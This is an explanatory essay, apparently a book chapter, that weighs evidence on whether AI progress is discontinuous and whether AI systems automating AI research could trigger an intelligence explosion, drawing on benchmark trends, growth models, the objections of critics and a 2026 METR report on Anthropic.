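The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on how any single test is scored. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI, undated) gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in December 2024. After April 2024, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, so progress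 sped up once and has been steady since.

By AI Impacts' standard, even a ten-year discontinuity on this index would be a leap of about 150 points, nearly four times the distance from GPT-4 to Astra. That standard is too demanding for a field that moves this fast, because a leap of 15 points in a month would count as only a one-year discontinuity but could still leave every competitor far behind. The index shows no leap of either size. But a combined index can hide jumps in single abilities. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months while the index stayed on trend.

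METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The recent rate is quite uncertain, since the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year if it doubled every 89 days, but sevenfold if it doubled every 4.2 months.

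Steady gains in reliability can make horizons grow this fast without any new part. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, it will finish half of the tasks that take 69 minutes. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to more than 11 hours. This example is simplified, since real mistakes are not spread so evenly.

The longest measured time horizons are too unreliable to show whether a jump has begun. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them take that long. Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours". A real horizon of 20 hours would be close to the trend and one of 200 hours would be far above it, but the test could hardly distinguish between them.

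### Reasoning models as a missing part

The best recent candidate for a missing part is extended reasoning. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. Krakauer gives each model in his sample a general score, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scored 58. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scored 86, and o1-preview, released four months after that, scored 100. Improvement sped up from 2 points a month to 3.5, but capability did not jump. This comparison rests on a few models that were close to the maximum on some of the tests.

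The gains were also uneven. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models gained more in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which need a long search for the answer, than in tests of general knowledge. An improvement to one shared method should have produced more even gains. But the faster growth that Epoch found began about five months before o1-preview came out, so reasoning models may not be its main cause. Nobody can date a change of slope that precisely, though.

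A slightly worse version did come first. In 2022, researchers at Google found that language models solved more problems when a prompt led them to write out their steps. OpenAI later trained a model to do this well, but its lead was short, at least on Krakauer's measure, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a score of 100. Both the earlier version and the short lead fit Christiano's account better than the idea that one team finds a secret and keeps it.

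Long-term memory may be the next missing part that developers supply, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing it. As in the ten-part job described earlier, a gap like this could hide progress in all the other parts. But developers already sell a weaker version, systems that keep notes and reread them, so real memory would add only the advantage of remembering over good note-taking. That advantage is small for an afternoon's work but could be very large for a year-long project. METR's current tasks are too short to measure it.

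## Whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap quickly

When people add a part that an AI system lacks, its capability rises once. If AI systems did the research, each improvement could help produce the next. Machines might then keep pulling further ahead of people even without an especially good discovery.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else holds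 the process back.

Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

Bostrom's 2014 book defines the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Once AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises as the AI gets better, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. The ratio helps organise the arguments, but it can't produce a forecast by itself because nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance.

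### A model that data can test

Economists use a similar model with quantities they can estimate. Let $A$ be the level of software, measured by efficiency. If $A$ doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It may be less than 1, since researchers often duplicate each other's work when there are more of them. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

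While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy equipment. If AI does all the research, and effort rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate becomes $kA^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate increases as $A$ grows if $r$ is above 1 and decreases if $r$ is below 1. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $A$ takes 0.87 times as long as the last if $r = 1.2$, and 1.23 times as long if $r = 0.7$.

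In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take three months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, a gain that would take a little over six years if efficiency tripled every year.

| Returns to research ($r$, with $\beta = 1$) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 7.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
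| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 17 months |
| 2 | Half | 6 months |

Both $r$ and the starting speed matter a great deal. If the first doubling took a year instead of three months, ten doublings would take nearly six years even with $r = 1.2$.

When $r$ is above 1, the equation also implies that software becomes infinitely good on a definite date, which can't happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even growth heading towards such a date is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest, because the time for one trip around the feedback loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. A company has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before the model can speed up research. If that takes at least three months, there can be at most four trips a year. The software could double on the first trip, quadruple on the second and improve 16-fold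 on the third, which is faster than exponential growth, without ever becoming infinite. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the same delay, the gain from each trip and the growing difficulty of further progress.

### How the structure of intelligence changes the model

The equation treats research as a single activity, but researchers have to choose a question, write code, run experiments, notice when a surprising result is only a bug, and decide what to try next. Suppose AI can do the work that takes up 80 days of a 100-day project. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so research becomes at most five times as fast (Amdahl's law). Automating 99% of the work would raise the limit to 100 times, so most of the possible speed-up depends on the last few abilities AI acquires.

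If the compact hypothesis is right, those abilities should improve along with the rest, and the remaining 20 days would shrink too. The ensemble hypothesis suggests that progress would come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units towards 50 and then stops falling. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new designs for models. Some of the easier tasks also leave little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed.

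*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly, but the number of apples in the basket that day is weak evidence of whether it can reach the high ones.

Strength in one ability can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A machine with poor judgment about which ideas are promising might do as well as an excellent scientist if it could test 1,000 ideas for every ten of hers, though testing that many would take a lot of computing power.

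### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the growth assumptions of Good's successors and their claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thought a claim this extraordinary needed much stronger evidence than Chalmers and Bostrom had given.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom estimates that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but the model already includes those in $\beta$. Over those roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. That makes $r$ roughly 5, far above what an acceleration requires. Better chips did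 not do the research, so chips didn't improve explosively. Thorstad's example therefore doesn't support his conclusion unless returns in AI research are much lower than they were for chips, which they may well be.

He also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In games such as chess, programs have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. But whether a gain counts as steady or exponential depends on the scale, and as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued, intelligence has no single correct scale. This problem weakens the hypothesis he attacked at least as much as it weakens his argument, because the hypothesis is a claim about orders of magnitude.

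Every growth process has physical limits. Those Thorstad cites, such as the size of transistors and the energy they need, mean that growth must end, but not that it will end before machines are far ahead of people. His strongest objection is that one slow step can hold back the whole process. Automation can't remove a bottleneck unless AI can do the slow step or find a way to avoid it.

### Estimates of the returns to research

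Researchers can estimate $r$ from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because the leading companies' staff grew two- or threefold a year and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. That gives an $r$ of about 1, which is the dividing line.

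Other estimates fall on both sides of it. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a central value of 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. None of these values comes from a period when AI did the research.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much more productive AI has to make research before progress can speed up without more computing power or staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, each 2.7-fold increase in either software efficiency or computing power raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. With $r = 1$, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes research 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it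 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive. The fourfold figure is also self-reported and probably too high, and it measures help with people's tasks, while total research output also depends on experiments.

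However, the threshold depends on which estimate of software progress is right. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the same formula gives a different threshold for each.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied $r$ if research effort triples each year | Threshold per point of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
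| 3 times (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough, so the calculation can't show that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. The researchers who made it don't claim that it can, and they think the benefit of each point has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

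### Whether computing power limits research

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% went to final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so if a company has enough chips for 50 large experiments a year, adding those researchers wouldn't let it run more.

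Better researchers could still learn more from the 50. They could choose more promising ideas, stop failed runs early, find bugs before a run starts, and get the same answer from smaller models. The dispute is about how far such improvements can go. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how readily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They could do so readily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

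They suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would hardly help but doubling both would, each limits how much the other can help.

Training has a similar problem, because many past improvements in software worked best on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is training computing power multiplied by a software factor $A$, but $A$ stops helping once it exceeds the computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing until computing power also grows. But researchers may have found methods that suit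 large models because companies kept building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods.

More capable AI can also earn money to pay for more chips, which is a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because people must build factories, power stations and data centres, and it can meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

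### What the companies reported in 2026

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Observers there disagreed about whether the growing use of AI in research was a step towards full automation or an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Most of the evidence since then comes from AI companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who produced the figure |
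|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| How often Claude makes a better research decision than a person | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
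| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models internally | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers first copied short pieces of code out of chatbots and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. OpenAI has also published a chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), in which its median researcher's spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures show that researchers find the tools worth using, but not how much faster the research goes, because spending is an input and engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

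The 26% figure is also easy to over-interpret, partly because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude did that quarter of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law if the rest went no faster. When Anthropic published the figure, it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

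METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, also found that AI working alone contributed little. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, or nearly three years of full-time work in total, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record, and they made only small improvements. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but an automated researcher at a leading AI company would face the same difficulty.

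Even so, on 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others warned in a paper that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the paper. They note that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this extra labour could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

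The comparison with millions of researchers counts only labour. If labour and experiments contributed equally to research effort, and computing power for experiments stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise effort about 32-fold. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the same increase might hardly raise effort. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Pachocki and Clark, who signed in a personal capacity, know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, but readers can't check what they know.

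### METR's report on Anthropic

The most important evidence came on 5 November, when four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that its AI systems were improving roughly twice as fast as they had been from March 2024 to October 2025 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

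This is a stronger claim than the companies' figures, because it concerns the pace of progress and comes from outsiders. The effect is also surprisingly large. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, training computing power grows four to five times a year, and this growth accounts for more than half of the index's yearly rise. If computing power kept growing at that rate, software would have to improve more than three times as fast to double the yearly rise. Anthropic may also have increased its computing power faster than usual, or had some good ideas without AI's help.

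The public record shows no such doubling, since the best score on Epoch's index has kept rising at about the same rate. Mowshowitz explains that the acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. A company that started out behind can also improve faster than the industry's best score for a while. The steady rise in Epoch's index is therefore compatible with the doubling but can't confirm it.

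Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could help competitors. The redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which the argument for further acceleration depends on. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Critics also point out that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work.

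If the report is right, it is now hard to argue that AI is just an ordinary software tool for research at Anthropic. But a doubled pace is not enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. If AI made research twice as fast and then stopped getting more helpful, progress would continue at the new rate. The best evidence of whether the pace is still rising would be several more measurements, made the same way every few months, together with the growth in computing power over the same period.

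### What fast and gradual mean in years

People who agree that progress will be fast may have very different speeds in mind. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Few recent models of takeoff support one that fast, since even one round of AI improving AI takes longer than that. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

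Progress at the recent pace would be gradual by comparison, though still quick by ordinary standards. The index has recently been rising by about 16 points a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, ten doublings of software efficiency would add about 45 points with no extra computing power. At that yearly pace, with both software and computing power growing, a rise of 45 points takes nearly three years. If AI did all the research, the same rise would take 17 months in the example with $r = 1.2$ and more than seven years in the one with $r = 0.7$. Even in the fast case, people would have time to notice what was happening, although governments often take longer than 17 months to pass a law.

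How fast progress becomes after full automation is a separate question from when automation arrives. Another press report on the September paper, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, says its authors thought that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take months. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that full automation of AI research in 2027 was less likely than not, but that he would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2018, says he now expects much faster gains within a year or two. These are informed guesses. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the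 growth of effective computing power (software efficiency multiplied by training computing power) would triple by 2029.

### Fast AI research and slower progress elsewhere

AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow kind. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to software, mathematics, games and similar fields than to cover everything, because a program can check results in those fields quickly.

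This fits Sotala's point that expertise depends on feedback. An AI company can find out overnight whether a change makes a small model learn faster, but it may take years to learn whether a prisoner should have stayed in prison.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI capable of replacing human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This claim is much broader than a prediction of faster AI research, because it includes fields such as chemistry and engineering, which also need laboratories and factories.

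The narrow loop could still lead to a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. That would supply the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked and help in fields where data is scarce. A company could then have a system that learned an unfamiliar job in days, even one it wasn't designed for. Without such a discovery, the company could have a system that is better than anyone at AI research and still need a person to run its office.
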